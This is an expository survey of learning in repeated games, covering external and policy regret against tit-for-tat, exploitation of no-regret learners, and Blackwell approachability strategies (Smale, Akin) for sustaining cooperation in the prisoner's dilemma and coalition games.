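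The prisoner's dilemma has only one coarse correlated equilibrium, in which both players always defect. If a player cooperates with probability p under some distribution of play, that player gains at least p by always defecting instead. Other games have many such equilibria, and low regret alone does not determine which one the players reach. Barnabé Monnot and Georgios Piliouras proved that for every coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-player game, some pair of no-regret learners converges to it, as Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) recount in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*.

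### Tit-for-tat and policy regret

No-regret play is not always good even for a selfish player, for example against tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

A player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 3 per round. External regret is calculated with tit-for-tat's moves held fixed at "cooperate", so constant defection is counted as earning 5 per round, and the cooperator has a regret of 2 per round. Constant defection would actually have earned 5 once and 1 in every later round. Alternating between the two moves earns 5 and 0 in turn, or 2.5 on average. In the long run no strategy averages more than 3 against tit-for-tat, so the cooperator is playing as well as possible despite the large regret.

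Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects has no external regret but earns only T + 4 over T rounds, while a player who always cooperates earns 3T. Policy regret measures this loss as the total that the best fixed action would have earned if used from the start, with the opponent reacting to it, minus the player's actual total. For the constant defector it is 2T − 4, or nearly 2 per round.

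Against tit-for-tat, exponential weights cooperates at most 294 times in 10,000 rounds. It therefore averages at most 1.12 points per round, at least 1.88 less than it would get by always cooperating. Any player with low external regret gets nearly the same result. The lost points are the player's own, so even a perfectly selfish player would do better by cooperating.

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2012) generalise this point in *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games*. They argue that the no-regret property depends on each player ignoring the others' possible reactions, and prove that nobody can achieve "no regrets" if even one player is slightly responsive. The result must concern regret that accounts for opponents' reactions, since a player can keep external regret low against any opponent.

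Low policy regret is possible against an opponent who reacts only to the player's last m moves. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2012 method for this case. The player divides the game into blocks much longer than m, repeats one action throughout each block, and runs a no-regret algorithm on the blocks. Against tit-for-tat with blocks of ten rounds, a cooperative block earns 30, or 27 after a defecting block. A defecting block earns 10, or 14 after a cooperative one. An algorithm that compares these totals learns to cooperate.

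With this method, regret grows faster than √T, and the player needs to know a limit on the opponent's memory. If that memory is unlimited, some opponents make every algorithm's policy regret grow in proportion to T. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies policy regret in games with hidden states, where the opponent reacts to the learner's recent policies instead of single moves.

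### When the two regrets conflict

Low policy regret does not imply low external regret, although it sounds like the stricter requirement. Against tit-for-tat, a player with low policy regret has to cooperate in almost every round, and its external regret is then about 2 per round. Arora and colleagues prove that it can also be impossible to keep both regrets low when the opponent has no stake in the outcome.

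In this example, the row player chooses a or b and the column player chooses c or d. The column player always gets 1. The row player gets 0 if the column player chooses d. If the column player chooses c, the row player gets 3/4 for a and 1 for b. The column player chooses c if the row player's previous move was a, and d otherwise.

Always playing a earns 3/4 per round and has no policy regret, but its external regret is 1/4 per round because b would have earned 1 against the same moves. To keep external regret low, the row player must almost never play a twice in a row. Almost all the payoff then comes from playing b right after a, which can happen in at most half the rounds, so the average payoff is at most about 1/2. Policy regret is therefore at least about 1/4 per round.

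Arora and colleagues also found a large class of cases in which the conflict disappears. They call an algorithm stable if changing the last m moves it has seen changes its next mix so little that the changes, added up over T rounds, stay below some S(T) that grows more slowly than T. Exponential weights is stable, with S(T) of order m√T, because a few recent moves have little effect compared with a long history. If both players use stable no-regret algorithms, each one's policy regret is at most their external regret plus a constant times S(T), because their opponent barely reacts to recent moves.

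This is a consistency result and does not guarantee the players high payoffs. Two exponential weights players in the prisoner's dilemma have low regret of both kinds and earn about 1 per round. Each is replying well to the other, because a no-regret opponent defects almost always, whatever the player does. Low policy regret therefore leads to a high payoff only if the opponent's reactions make one possible.

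A policy equilibrium is the counterpart of a coarse correlated equilibrium for play with low policy regret. It is a distribution over reaction rules instead of moves, in which no player can gain by switching to a fixed action once the other's rule has responded. Arora and colleagues prove that every coarse correlated equilibrium corresponds to a policy equilibrium, and that some policy equilibria correspond to no coarse correlated equilibrium. For instance, two tit-for-tat players who keep cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma are in a policy equilibrium, because switching to constant defection would lower a player's payoff from 3 to 1.

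### Comparing whole strategies

Arora and colleagues compare the player only with fixed actions. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) compares the player with other strategies, which may depend on past play and change over time, and calls the measure repeated policy regret. Its prisoner's dilemma uses the payoffs above divided by 5. When both players use tit-for-tat, external regret grows in proportion to T, but repeated policy regret does not.

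Liu and colleagues prove that low repeated policy regret is impossible in general unless the comparison strategy changes slowly and neither it nor the opponents can remember the past perfectly. They require the influence of a past move to fade exponentially, at a rate set by a parameter γ. Limiting memory to the last m moves is not enough, because a player can pass on information about earlier events through its choice of recent moves.

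This condition severely limits cooperation. Tit-for-tat violates it, because its next move depends entirely on a single past move. One of the paper's efficient algorithms minimises a simplified, local version of the regret, and for two players its guarantee requires γ to be at most 1/8. An opponent's chance of cooperating can then differ by at most 1/15 between any two histories. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating loses the player at least 1 immediately, and reactions this weak can return only about a third of that later, so defection remains the better choice. Another of the paper's algorithms allows stronger reactions, such as a noisy tit-for-tat, but requires the opponents to change their strategies slowly and every player to keep some minimum probability on every action.

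Liu and colleagues tested the local version on the Stag Hunt. Each player gets 1 if both hunt stag and 0.5 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter gets 0.8. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the other player hunts stag with probability above 2/3, so ordinary learners can easily settle on hare. In 10,000 runs of 100,000 iterations each, with random starting strategies and memories of one to three rounds, Liu and colleagues found that minimising the new regret can lead players to the better equilibrium.

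The experiment shows progress on coordination. It is weaker evidence about the prisoner's dilemma, because hunting stag together is an equilibrium of the single-round Stag Hunt, while mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the single-round prisoner's dilemma. In theory, players who all have low repeated policy regret approximate an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, but in the prisoner's dilemma those equilibria include both players always defecting. Liu and colleagues leave open whether their methods provably select the good equilibria.

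A different type of learner can learn to cooperate on its own. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that play against themselves and use Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. It gives broad conditions under which these agents learn Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result, changes it after a bad one, and cooperates when paired with itself.

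### When the players want the same thing

Regret minimisers can do badly even without a conflict of interest. Loftin and colleagues describe a game in which both players always get the same payoff, which is 2 if both play A, 1 if both play B, and 0 if they differ. If both play B in every round, neither has any regret, because switching to A while the other plays B would earn 0. Yet each gets half of what they would have earned if both had played A.

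The outcome two no-regret learners reach depends on where they start. A is the better reply only if the partner plays A with probability above 1/3. If both start by playing A with probability 0.3, A earns 0.6 and B earns 0.7, so both learners move towards B, which makes B an even better reply.

A partner who plays A in every round solves the problem. Each time the learner plays B, its regret then rises by 2, so over 10,000 rounds exponential weights plays B at most 59 times on average. This case best supports Marks's view. A no-regret learner does cooperate when its partner cooperates unconditionally and cooperating is the learner's best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner's cooperation depends on the learner's, and external regret does not account for that dependence.

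### Exploiting a learner

An opponent with other aims can use the same predictability. The Stackelberg value is the most a player can earn by committing publicly to a mix when the other player gives the best reply. As Dann and colleagues recount, Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed in 2019 that a strategic opponent can always get this value against a no-regret learner. The opponent can do this by repeatedly playing the right mix, adjusted slightly to break ties, because a learner with low regret has to give the best reply in almost every round.

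An opponent can get more against some no-regret learners. In the following game, each cell lists the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Learner plays X | Learner plays Y | Learner plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays L | 0, 1 | −10, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Opponent plays R | 1, −3 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

If the opponent commits to playing R with probability q, the learner's best reply is X for q up to 1/4, Y for q between 1/4 and 1/2, and Z for q above 1/2. The opponent earns q against X, loses heavily against Y and earns nothing against Z, so the Stackelberg value is 1/4.

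Suppose the opponent plays L for 600 rounds and then R for 600, against a learner who always plays the action with the highest total so far. In a long game, exponential weights does this here in all but a small share of rounds. After the first half, X has a total of 600. It then loses 3 per round but keeps the lead for another 200 rounds. Y leads for the remaining 400, and Z, which starts the second half at −600, reaches 0 only at the end. The opponent earns 1 in each of the last 600 rounds, so it averages 0.5 over the whole game, twice the Stackelberg value.

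The learner's total is 0. Always playing Y or always playing Z would also have earned 0, so the learner has no external regret. But playing Z each time it played Y would have gained 400, so its swap regret is large. Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent can't get more than the Stackelberg value against a learner with no swap regret, and Mansour, Mohri, Schneider and Sivan proved in 2022 that no weaker condition is enough. Marks's claim that no-regret learners are not vulnerable to exploitation therefore needs qualifying. Low external regret protects what the learner could have secured alone, which is 0 in this game, but it doesn't limit the opponent to what an honest commitment would earn.

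### Learning to cooperate with an adaptive partner

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games*, prove that no learner can reliably do better by working out how its partner reacts. They measure success by adaptive regret, the difference between the long-run average payoff that the best strategy on some list would have earned if used from the first round and the learner's own average. Like policy regret, it takes the partner's reactions into account.

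Their introductory example is a game with shared payoffs. The learner picks a₁ or a₂ and the partner picks b₁, b₂ or b₃. Matching numbers give 2, b₃ always gives 1, and the other two combinations give 0. One possible partner plays b₁ until the learner plays a₂, and then plays b₃ forever. Another plays b₂ until the learner plays a₁, and then plays b₃ forever. Each would cooperate perfectly with a learner who made the right first move, but the learner can't know which move that is. Choosing at random gives an expected average payoff of 1.5 instead of 2, so the learner has an adaptive regret of 0.5.

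Partners who never forgive a mistake seem unrealistic for a cooperative task, so Loftin and Oliehoek next rule them out. Earlier algorithms succeed if the learner can judge any strategy on the list after a fixed number of rounds, whatever happened before. But this condition excludes some ordinary partners, such as one who uses fictitious play and so replies to the learner's average past move. If the learner has played a₁ for 1,000 rounds and switches to a₂, the partner takes about 1,000 rounds to follow, and the payoff is 0 in the meantime. A learner who gives up after 500 rounds concludes that a₂ is worthless.

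Loftin and Oliehoek therefore ask only that the partner be open-ended: from any point on, if the learner commits to a strategy on the list for good, the average payoff eventually reaches a value that does not depend on the past. Fictitious play meets this condition in every game with shared payoffs. Yet for every N ≥ 3 there is a game with N actions per player in which, for any learning algorithm, some open-ended partner causes an adaptive regret of nearly

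½ × ((N − 2)/N)²,

with payoffs between 0 and 1. This is about 0.06 for N = 3 and 0.32 for N = 10, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows. The partner in the proof keeps lengthening the time for which the learner must commit before seeing any result, so the learner never finds out what a commitment is worth.

Loftin and colleagues obtained a positive result two years later by assuming more about the partner and giving the learner data. The partner comes from a population in which each member has low external regret against everyone, and any two members do about as well together as in some Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium (here, one that no other Nash equilibrium improves on for both players). The learner sees records of members playing with each other and tries to ensure that a new partner does as well as in the least favourable of these equilibria.

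Neither low regret nor cooperating well with each other is enough on its own. Members with low regret may all settle on poor equilibria, and then even unlimited data contains nothing better to learn. Members who cooperate well with each other but lack low regret may open with a secret handshake of k moves and punish forever anyone who gets it wrong. With n actions per player there are n^(2k) possible joint handshakes, and the learner needs to have seen nearly all of them.

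With both properties, the learner can imitate a member for a short opening phase and then commit. If the partner played several different moves in that phase, the learner picks one of them at random, in proportion to how often it occurred, and for the rest of the game plays the mix of its own moves that it had played alongside that move. The partner has low regret, so in the long run it gives nearly its best reply to this mix, which earns at least as much as the picked move did in the opening phase. On average over the random pick, the partner does about as well as in the opening phase.

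The amount of data the learner needs grows exponentially with the length of the opening phase, whereas for pure imitation it grows exponentially with the length of the whole game. With two actions per player, the main factor in the bound is 2¹² for an opening phase of five rounds, compared with 2²⁰² for imitating 100 rounds.

The result covers coordination on a good equilibrium, including in the game with payoffs 2, 1 and 0, but not mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The only Nash equilibrium of a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so by this standard two players who defect and earn 1 each have cooperated successfully.

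### One no-regret seller in a cartel

Cooperation between players sometimes harms outsiders, who then benefit if one player can't sustain it. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, study N sellers who set prices between 0 and 1 in every round. Costs are zero, and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Most of the sellers use AI agents, whose strategies they model as an equilibrium of the repeated game. The agents can therefore keep the price at 1 by threatening to punish anyone who undercuts it. One seller sets prices by hand, which they model as a no-regret strategy.

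If the threat is to charge 0 forever, the no-regret seller soon undercuts and the price falls to 0. The agents can instead threaten a higher price, such as 1/N, which still deters undercutting and leaves the price at about 1/N after a defection. Collina and colleagues prove that no equilibrium can keep the price much higher. If a seller whose cartel profit was at or below the median switches to a no-regret strategy, the average price falls to at most (ln N + 1)/N, which is about 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with a hundred.

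The reason is easiest to see for a seller who earned at most 1/N per round, an equal share of the cartel's profit. Because the cartel was in equilibrium, this seller cannot earn noticeably more than 1/N by switching to a no-regret strategy. Low regret then means no fixed price p would have earned more than about 1/N either. A fixed price p earns p whenever all the other sellers charge more, so they can all charge more than p in at most a fraction 1/(Np) of the rounds. This limits the average of the others' lowest price to at most (ln N + 1)/N.

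When M sellers switch, whoever they are, the average price is at most M/e^(M−1), which is about 0.41 for three sellers and 0.09 for five. The agents can protect the cartel only if they can adapt their strategies to which sellers have switched. If they can, the price can stay high for any number of sellers.

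## Using approachability to sustain cooperation

The regret minimisers of the previous section fail to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because their payoff vectors list only the player's own regrets. Blackwell's theorem allows any payoff vector, so the player can track both players' payoffs instead. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the player's own payoff first, a round yields (3,3) if both cooperate, (1,1) if both defect, (0,5) if only the player cooperates and (5,0) if only the opponent does. We can now ask where the player can force the average payoff (a,b) to go.

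### Mutual cooperation as a target

The single point (3,3), the most obvious target, fails the response condition. Against an opponent who always defects, the player can only produce mixtures of (0,5) and (1,1). The closest of these to (3,3) is about (0.65, 2.41), so the average payoff always stays at least about 2.43 from the target. Any target that requires the player to average more than 1 fails for the same reason.

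An approachable target must contain some mixture of (0,5) and (1,1), in case the opponent always defects, and some mixture of (3,3) and (5,0), in case the opponent always cooperates. The diagonal a = b meets both conditions because it contains (1,1) and (3,3). It also meets the corresponding condition when the opponent mixes. The two payoffs differ only when exactly one side cooperates, and then by 5, so if the player cooperates with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the expected difference a − b is 5(q − p). A player who knew q could make the expected payoffs equal by choosing p = q.

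A slightly wider target gives the player some room for generosity. It is the band of points with

b − δ ≤ a ≤ b,

where δ is a small positive number. In this band the player never does better than the opponent and never falls more than δ behind.

### Smale's good strategies

The mathematician Smale (1980), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Dynamical Systems Associated to Non-Cooperative Games*, studied players with bounded memory, who know only the average payoffs so far. His "good" strategies cooperate unless the player has fallen too far behind. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin recast the idea in 2005 as a Blackwell strategy for the band:

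- if a > b, cooperate;
- if a < b − δ, defect;
- otherwise do either, or choose at random.

The proof has one case for each edge of the band. If a > b, the player cooperates, and the next payoff is (3,3) or (0,5), both of which satisfy a ≤ b. If a < b − δ, the player defects, and the next payoff is (1,1) or (5,0), both of which satisfy a ≥ b − δ. Whenever the average is outside the band, the next payoff is therefore on the band's side of the nearest edge, as Blackwell's proof requires.

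Behrstock, Benaïm and Hirsch (2015), in *Smale Strategies for Network Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, reduce this to an observation about any vector game. Suppose one action keeps some linear function of the payoff at or below α whatever the opponent does, and another keeps it at or above β. If a player uses the first action when the function's average is above α, and the second when it is below β, the average will approach the range between the two values.

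We can also find the rate by counting. Let G be the player's total payoff minus the opponent's. G changes by at most 5 in a round, cannot rise when the player cooperates, and cannot fall when the player defects. The player cooperates whenever G is positive, so G never exceeds 5. The player defects whenever G is below −δt, so after T rounds G is at least −δT − 5. The average payoff is therefore within the band up to an error of 5/T, which shrinks much faster than Blackwell's general 1/√T. Akin's *Good Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) proves a 1/T rate for a wider class of rules, even if the player adopts the rule only after a long stretch of other play.

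Smale assumed that the opponent also looks only at average payoffs, but Benaïm and colleagues point out that the band argument needs no assumption about the opponent.

### What the opponent can earn

The two payoffs in a round add up to at most 6. In the band b ≤ a + δ, so 2b ≤ a + b + δ ≤ 6 + δ, and the opponent's long-run average is at most

3 + δ/2.

The exact maximum is 3 + 2δ/5, which an opponent reaches by defecting in a fraction δ/5 of the rounds against a player who cooperates everywhere in the band. With δ = 0.1, this opponent defects in 2% of rounds and earns 3.04, while the player earns 2.94. The player's long-run average is at least 1 − δ/2, since the payoffs add up to at least 2.

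An opponent who understands the rule can therefore gain almost nothing by exploiting it, and a constant defector earns about 2 less per round than a cooperator. But the rule sustains cooperation only if the opponent takes the player's reactions into account. An exponential weights learner ignores them, so it still defects almost always, and both sides earn little more than 1 per round.

The good player has an external regret of about 2 per round against someone who always cooperates. It defects at most once, because one defection puts it ahead and the rule then requires it to cooperate from then on.

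Smale's original rule has two further conditions, which Plaskacz and Zwierzchowska (2018) restate for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in *Dynamical Systems Associated with the β-Core in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. With the payoffs used here, the player also defects if a is below 1 or b is above 3. Defecting always gives the player at least 1 and the opponent at most 1, so both conditions work by the same halfspace argument. They cap the opponent's long-run average at exactly 3, without the extra δ/2, so two players who use Smale's rule are in a Nash equilibrium among strategies that depend only on average payoffs.

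### Two good players, or many

When both players use the three-part rule, one player's band requires a ≤ b and the other's requires b ≤ a, so the average payoff approaches the diagonal. The players may still not cooperate, because (1,1) is also on the diagonal. The rule allows both players to defect everywhere inside their bands. If they do, they start level, both defect, stay level, and earn 1 per round forever.

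Benaïm and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that at least one player's probability of cooperating varies continuously with the average payoff. Inside the band it could be 1 − (b − a)/δ, for example. The probability is 1 when a > b, so by continuity it is also 1 when a = b. Near the diagonal this player almost always cooperates, so nearly every payoff is (3,3) or (0,5). Each (0,5) pushes the average away from the diagonal, so the average can stay near the diagonal only if almost all payoffs are (3,3). With probability 1, the average payoff converges to (3,3), the payoff of mutual cooperation.

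If δ = 0, the probability of cooperating must jump at the diagonal, and Benaïm and colleagues could not predict where two such players end up. With δ > 0 and continuous rules, Behrstock and colleagues show that the two players' rules form a δ-Nash equilibrium, so neither player can gain more than δ by switching strategies.

Behrstock and colleagues extend the result to N players, each of whom cooperates or defects with everyone at once. They assume that defecting always gives the individual a higher payoff, that a defector gains from others' cooperation, and that universal cooperation gives the highest total payoff. Each good player compares their own average with the mean of all the others' averages, cooperating if they are level or ahead and defecting if they are more than δ behind. If everyone does this and at least one rule is continuous, the average payoffs converge to those of universal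 cooperation. If all the rules are continuous, the strategies also form a δ(N − 1)-Nash equilibrium.

If only k of the N players follow the rule, the others can get ahead of them by up to

δ(N − 1)/(N − k)

on average. Suppose four people decide each round whether to pay 1 into a fund that returns 0.5 to everyone for each contribution. With δ = 0.1, two outsiders can be at most 0.15 ahead of the two good players. A single outsider facing three good players can be 0.3 ahead, because each good player also compares themselves with two others who are equally far behind. The tolerance δ therefore has to shrink as the group grows.

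### Remembering one round instead of the average

Tit-for-tat also sustains cooperation, using only the last round. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, identified the memory-one rules that support cooperation in the same strong sense, and his 2017 paper compares them with Smale's. A memory-one rule consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. For example, p_CD is the probability of cooperating after a round in which the player cooperated and the opponent defected.

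Akin wants a good rule to keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, so p_CC = 1. He also wants it to protect the player, in that the opponent can average 3 or more only if both average exactly 3. With the present payoffs, a rule with p_CC = 1 has this property exactly when

(2/3) × p_DC < 1 − p_CD and p_DD < 1 − p_CD.

Tit-for-tat has p_CD = 0, p_DC = 1 and p_DD = 0, so it passes. But it fails Akin's remaining requirement, that two good players return to mutual cooperation whatever happened earlier. After one mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat players alternate between (0,5) and (5,0) and average 2.5 each. After a round of mutual defection, they never cooperate again.

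Forgiveness solves this problem. If both players cooperate with probability g even after the other has defected, they reach lasting mutual cooperation with probability 1, and the protection inequalities hold as long as g is below 1/3. Forgiveness lowers the player's payoff against a constant defector. With g = 0.1, the player averages 0.9 and the defector 1.4. With a band of δ = 0.1, the worst case is 0.98 for the player and 1.08 for the defector.

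The band doesn't quite meet Akin's standard of protection, because the opponent can earn 3.04. Akin shows that a player who tracks average payoffs can meet it by aiming for a sloped line instead. The player chooses a line through (3,3) with a slope between 0 and 1, cooperates when the average payoff is on or below the line, and defects when it is above. The average payoff approaches this line against every opponent. With a slope of 0.9, the opponent's shortfall from 3 is 90% of the player's, so the opponent cannot reach 3 unless the player does. A constant defector ends up with about 1.16, and the player with about 0.96.

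### Coalitions as the player

In games with more than two players, a group may also act together. Robert Aumann defined a strong equilibrium as a set of strategies from which no coalition of any size, from one player to all of them, can deviate in a way that benefits every member.

The matching idea for a single round is the β-core, the set of outcomes that all the players could produce together and that no coalition can block. A coalition can block an outcome that gives each player j a payoff d(j) if, for every joint action of the outsiders, it has a reply that gives each member j more than d(j).

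In the prisoner's dilemma, either player alone can block any outcome that gives them less than 1, and the two together can block any outcome if another would give both of them more. The outcomes that cannot be blocked form a bent line from (1, 4.33) through (3,3) to (4.33, 1). Under the folk theorem, the infinitely repeated game has a larger set of Nash equilibrium payoffs, which includes (1,1) and every other achievable average payoff that gives each player at least the level the others can hold them to.

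Aumann proved in 1959 that the strong equilibrium payoffs of the infinitely repeated game are exactly the β-core of the single round. Sorin sketches the proof. If d is in the β-core, the players follow a fixed sequence of moves whose payoffs average d. If a coalition departs from the sequence, the outsiders switch permanently to a joint action against which no reply gives every member of the coalition more than d. If d is not in the β-core, some coalition has a reply to whatever mix the outsiders play that gives every member more than d. The coalition knows the outsiders' strategies, so it can work out their next mix and choose such a reply in every round.

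The punishment works for the same reason that an opponent can keep Blackwell's player away from an unapproachable set by repeating one action. *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (Aumann, 2025, a reprint of the 1959 paper) has a separate section on applying approachability and excludability.

Sorin also reports that Jean-François Mertens used Blackwell's theorem in 1980 to answer the related question of what a coalition can force without knowing the outsiders' strategies. The coalition is Blackwell's player, with one payoff coordinate per member, and the target is the set of all vectors that give each member j at least d(j). The response condition holds if the coalition can reply to each action of the outsiders in a way that puts the payoff vector in the target, which is the β notion of what a coalition can secure. By Blackwell's theorem, the coalition can then force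 the same payoffs in the long run without seeing the outsiders' moves in advance.

The set of payoffs a coalition can secure in the β sense is therefore convex, because in the repeated game the coalition can alternate between two strategies and force the average of the two payoffs. Two separate coalitions that merge can also secure at least what they could secure apart. This is hard to see in a single round, where each coalition would have to wait for the other's move before replying, but in the repeated game each follows its own strategy.

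A strong equilibrium need not exist. Suppose three people divide 3 units by majority vote in each round. Under any division, two of them together receive at most 2 units, and they can vote to split all 3 between themselves. The β-core is empty, so no arrangement is safe from every coalition, however long the game lasts.

Coalition members also need a way to coordinate. *Adaptation, coordination, and local interactions via distributed approachability* (Bauso, 2017) models a team facing a team of adversaries, where each agent sees and influences only two coordinates of the payoff vector. Each agent pushes back in proportion to the imbalance it sees, up to a limit. If the adversaries' actions depend only on the current average payoff and the team's combined influence is large enough to outweigh theirs, the average converges to a set of rest points where the two sides' effects balance.

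### Gaining from a favourable opponent

A player who aims for the diagonal has a guarantee against the worst opponent, but that guarantee allows (1,1) even if the opponent is friendly. *Opportunistic Approachability and Generalized No-Regret Problems* (Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin, 2014) introduced a stronger goal. The player fixes a response x*(y) to each opponent action y. If the opponent's actions all stay within some convex set Q, which the player doesn't know in advance, the average payoff must approach S(Q), the smallest convex set that contains the payoffs u(x*(y),y) for y in Q.

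Suppose the player's response is to cooperate with the same probability, q, as the opponent. Each player's expected payoff is then 1 + 3q − q². If the opponent always cooperates with probability at least 0.9, S(Q) is the segment from (2.89, 2.89) to (3, 3), and an opportunistic strategy guarantees that the average payoffs approach this segment.

Opportunistic approachability also applies to targets that no player can force. *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* suggests using the response whose payoff is closest to the desired target. If the target is (3,3) and the opponent always cooperates, the average payoff then converges to (3,3). But the closest point to (3,3) against a constant defector is (0.65, 2.41), so the player would keep cooperating in about 35% of rounds with someone who never does. Copying the opponent gives up less payoff and gives the opponent a stronger reason to cooperate.

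Bernstein and colleagues' algorithm, like Perchet's from 2009, relies on calibrated forecasts. With standard forecasting methods, the number of rounds it needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the opponent's action set. The 2026 algorithm avoids forecasts by dividing the game into blocks.

1. At the start of each block, an outer no-regret algorithm chooses a direction θ.
2. Within the block, a fresh inner no-regret algorithm chooses the player's actions x to keep ⟨θ,u(x,yₜ)⟩ small.
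3. At the end of the block, the player computes the opponent's average action ȳ and the target point u(x*(ȳ),ȳ). This point is in S(Q), because Q is convex and so contains ȳ.
4. The gap between the block's average payoff and the target point becomes the outer algorithm's feedback.

The halfspace oracle would be too cautious here, because it guards against actions the opponent may never take. The inner algorithm's regret is measured only on the actions the opponent actually took. Always playing x*(ȳ) against those actions would have done exactly as well in direction θ as the target point. So the block's average payoff exceeds the target point in direction θ by at most the inner regret. The outer algorithm then keeps the gap small in every direction.

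With about √T blocks of √T rounds, both regrets per step are of order T^(−1/4), ignoring factors that depend on the dimension. For a million rounds this is about 0.03, compared with 0.001 for the usual 1/√T. An algorithm that takes longer to run achieves T^(−1/3). The optimal 1/√T rate is achievable when the payoff is a single number or the opponent's action set has at most two dimensions (it has one in the prisoner's dilemma). It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can achieve this rate in general.

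Some dependence on dimension is unavoidable. In each round, an opponent can reveal a new, random component of their behaviour that the player cannot guess, while in hindsight the right response to all the components would have earned the maximum.

The opponent may also stray from Q in a fraction ε of its actions. The extra error is then of order ε^(1/3), again ignoring dimension, but the algorithm can be very slow unless the response changes gradually with y. In general, no algorithm can give a similar guarantee if the opponent's actions are only close to Q. For example, if the response jumps at y = 1 and the opponent always plays 1, the sets Q = {1 − ε} and Q = {1 + ε} are both close to the opponent's play, but their targets can be so far apart that no average payoff is near both.

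### Who chooses the target

Approachability lets the player enforce a target, but the target need not be cooperative. Akin's construction works for many lines besides those through (3,3). On a horizontal line with b between 1 and 3, the player fixes the opponent's long-run payoff, whatever the opponent does. A line through (1,1) with slope 1/2 lets the player extort the opponent, who gains only half as much above 1 as the player does. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate in every round, which gives the player 3.5 and the opponent 2.25.

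Two players may also choose incompatible targets. Plaskacz and Zwierzchowska let each player pick a point in the β-core and defect whenever the average payoff is above the line from the mutual-defection payoff to that point, up to a small tolerance. The game's payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. An altruist aims for 1.5 for themselves and 2.25 for the other player, an egoist aims for the reverse, and a balanced player aims for 2 each. The table lists the long-run payoff of the player in each row.

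| | Against altruist | Against balanced player | Against egoist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Balanced player | 2 | 2 | about 1 |
| Egoist | 2.25 | about 1 | about 1 |

When the two players together claim more than is available, play ends close to mutual defection, even if only one of them is greedy. In a population where the more successful types spread, Plaskacz and Zwierzchowska find that the stable mixture is two-thirds altruists and one-third egoists. The balanced players, who use Smale's rule, die out, and the average payoff is about 1.83 instead of 2.

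### Equal payoffs in unequal games

The band compares the players' payoffs directly, which is harmless in a symmetric game. If all the opponent's payoffs are doubled, mutual cooperation gives (3,6) and mutual defection gives (1,2). The opponent's preferences stay the same, but the band is no longer approachable for δ < 1, because a constant defector earns at least 1 more than the player in every round. Against a constant cooperator, a player who insists on equal average payoffs defects in three rounds out of eight, and both average 3.75.

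A player can avoid this by using the line through the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. This line is approachable in any two-player prisoner's dilemma, since being the only cooperator always puts the player on one side of it and being the only defector puts them on the other. However, it preserves whatever division of gains mutual cooperation produces. If cooperation raises one player's payoff from 1 to 1.1 and the other's from 1 to 10, points on the line pair each gain of 0.1 for the first player with a gain of 9 for the second. The theorem doesn't establish whether this division is fair.

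Behrstock and colleagues encounter a version of this problem in networks, where players have different numbers of neighbours and play a separate prisoner's dilemma with each. They weight each player's payoff from each neighbour, and each player compares the weighted total they earn from their neighbours with the weighted total the neighbours earn from them. All the weights are the same if every player divides their attention equally among their neighbours.

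### What a long-run average hides

In the early rounds, a good player reacts almost as quickly as tit-for-tat, because one unanswered defection creates an average gap well above δ. After 10,000 rounds of mutual cooperation with δ = 0.1, the tolerated total gap is 1,000 points. If the player cooperates everywhere in the band, the opponent can then defect about 200 times in a row before the player responds.

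Spread over the whole game, this gains the opponent only about 0.04 per round, consistent with the bound, but the gain is large for an opponent who discounts the future. If each round counts for 99% of the one before, 200 rounds at 5 followed by permanent mutual defection give a discounted average of about 4.5 per round from the start of those 200 rounds, compared with 3 for continued cooperation. A player could limit the damage by comparing total payoffs instead of averages, but would then forgive accidents less readily. Using only recent rounds could also limit it, but the player would then ignore older imbalances in payoffs.

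Sorin shows that if the prisoner's dilemma lasts a known number of rounds, every Nash equilibrium gives both players the mutual-defection payoff. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. Cooperation can survive if the players ignore small gains. For a long enough game, Sorin describes an approximate equilibrium in which both players cooperate until shortly before the end, and either responds to an earlier defection by defecting for the rest of the game.
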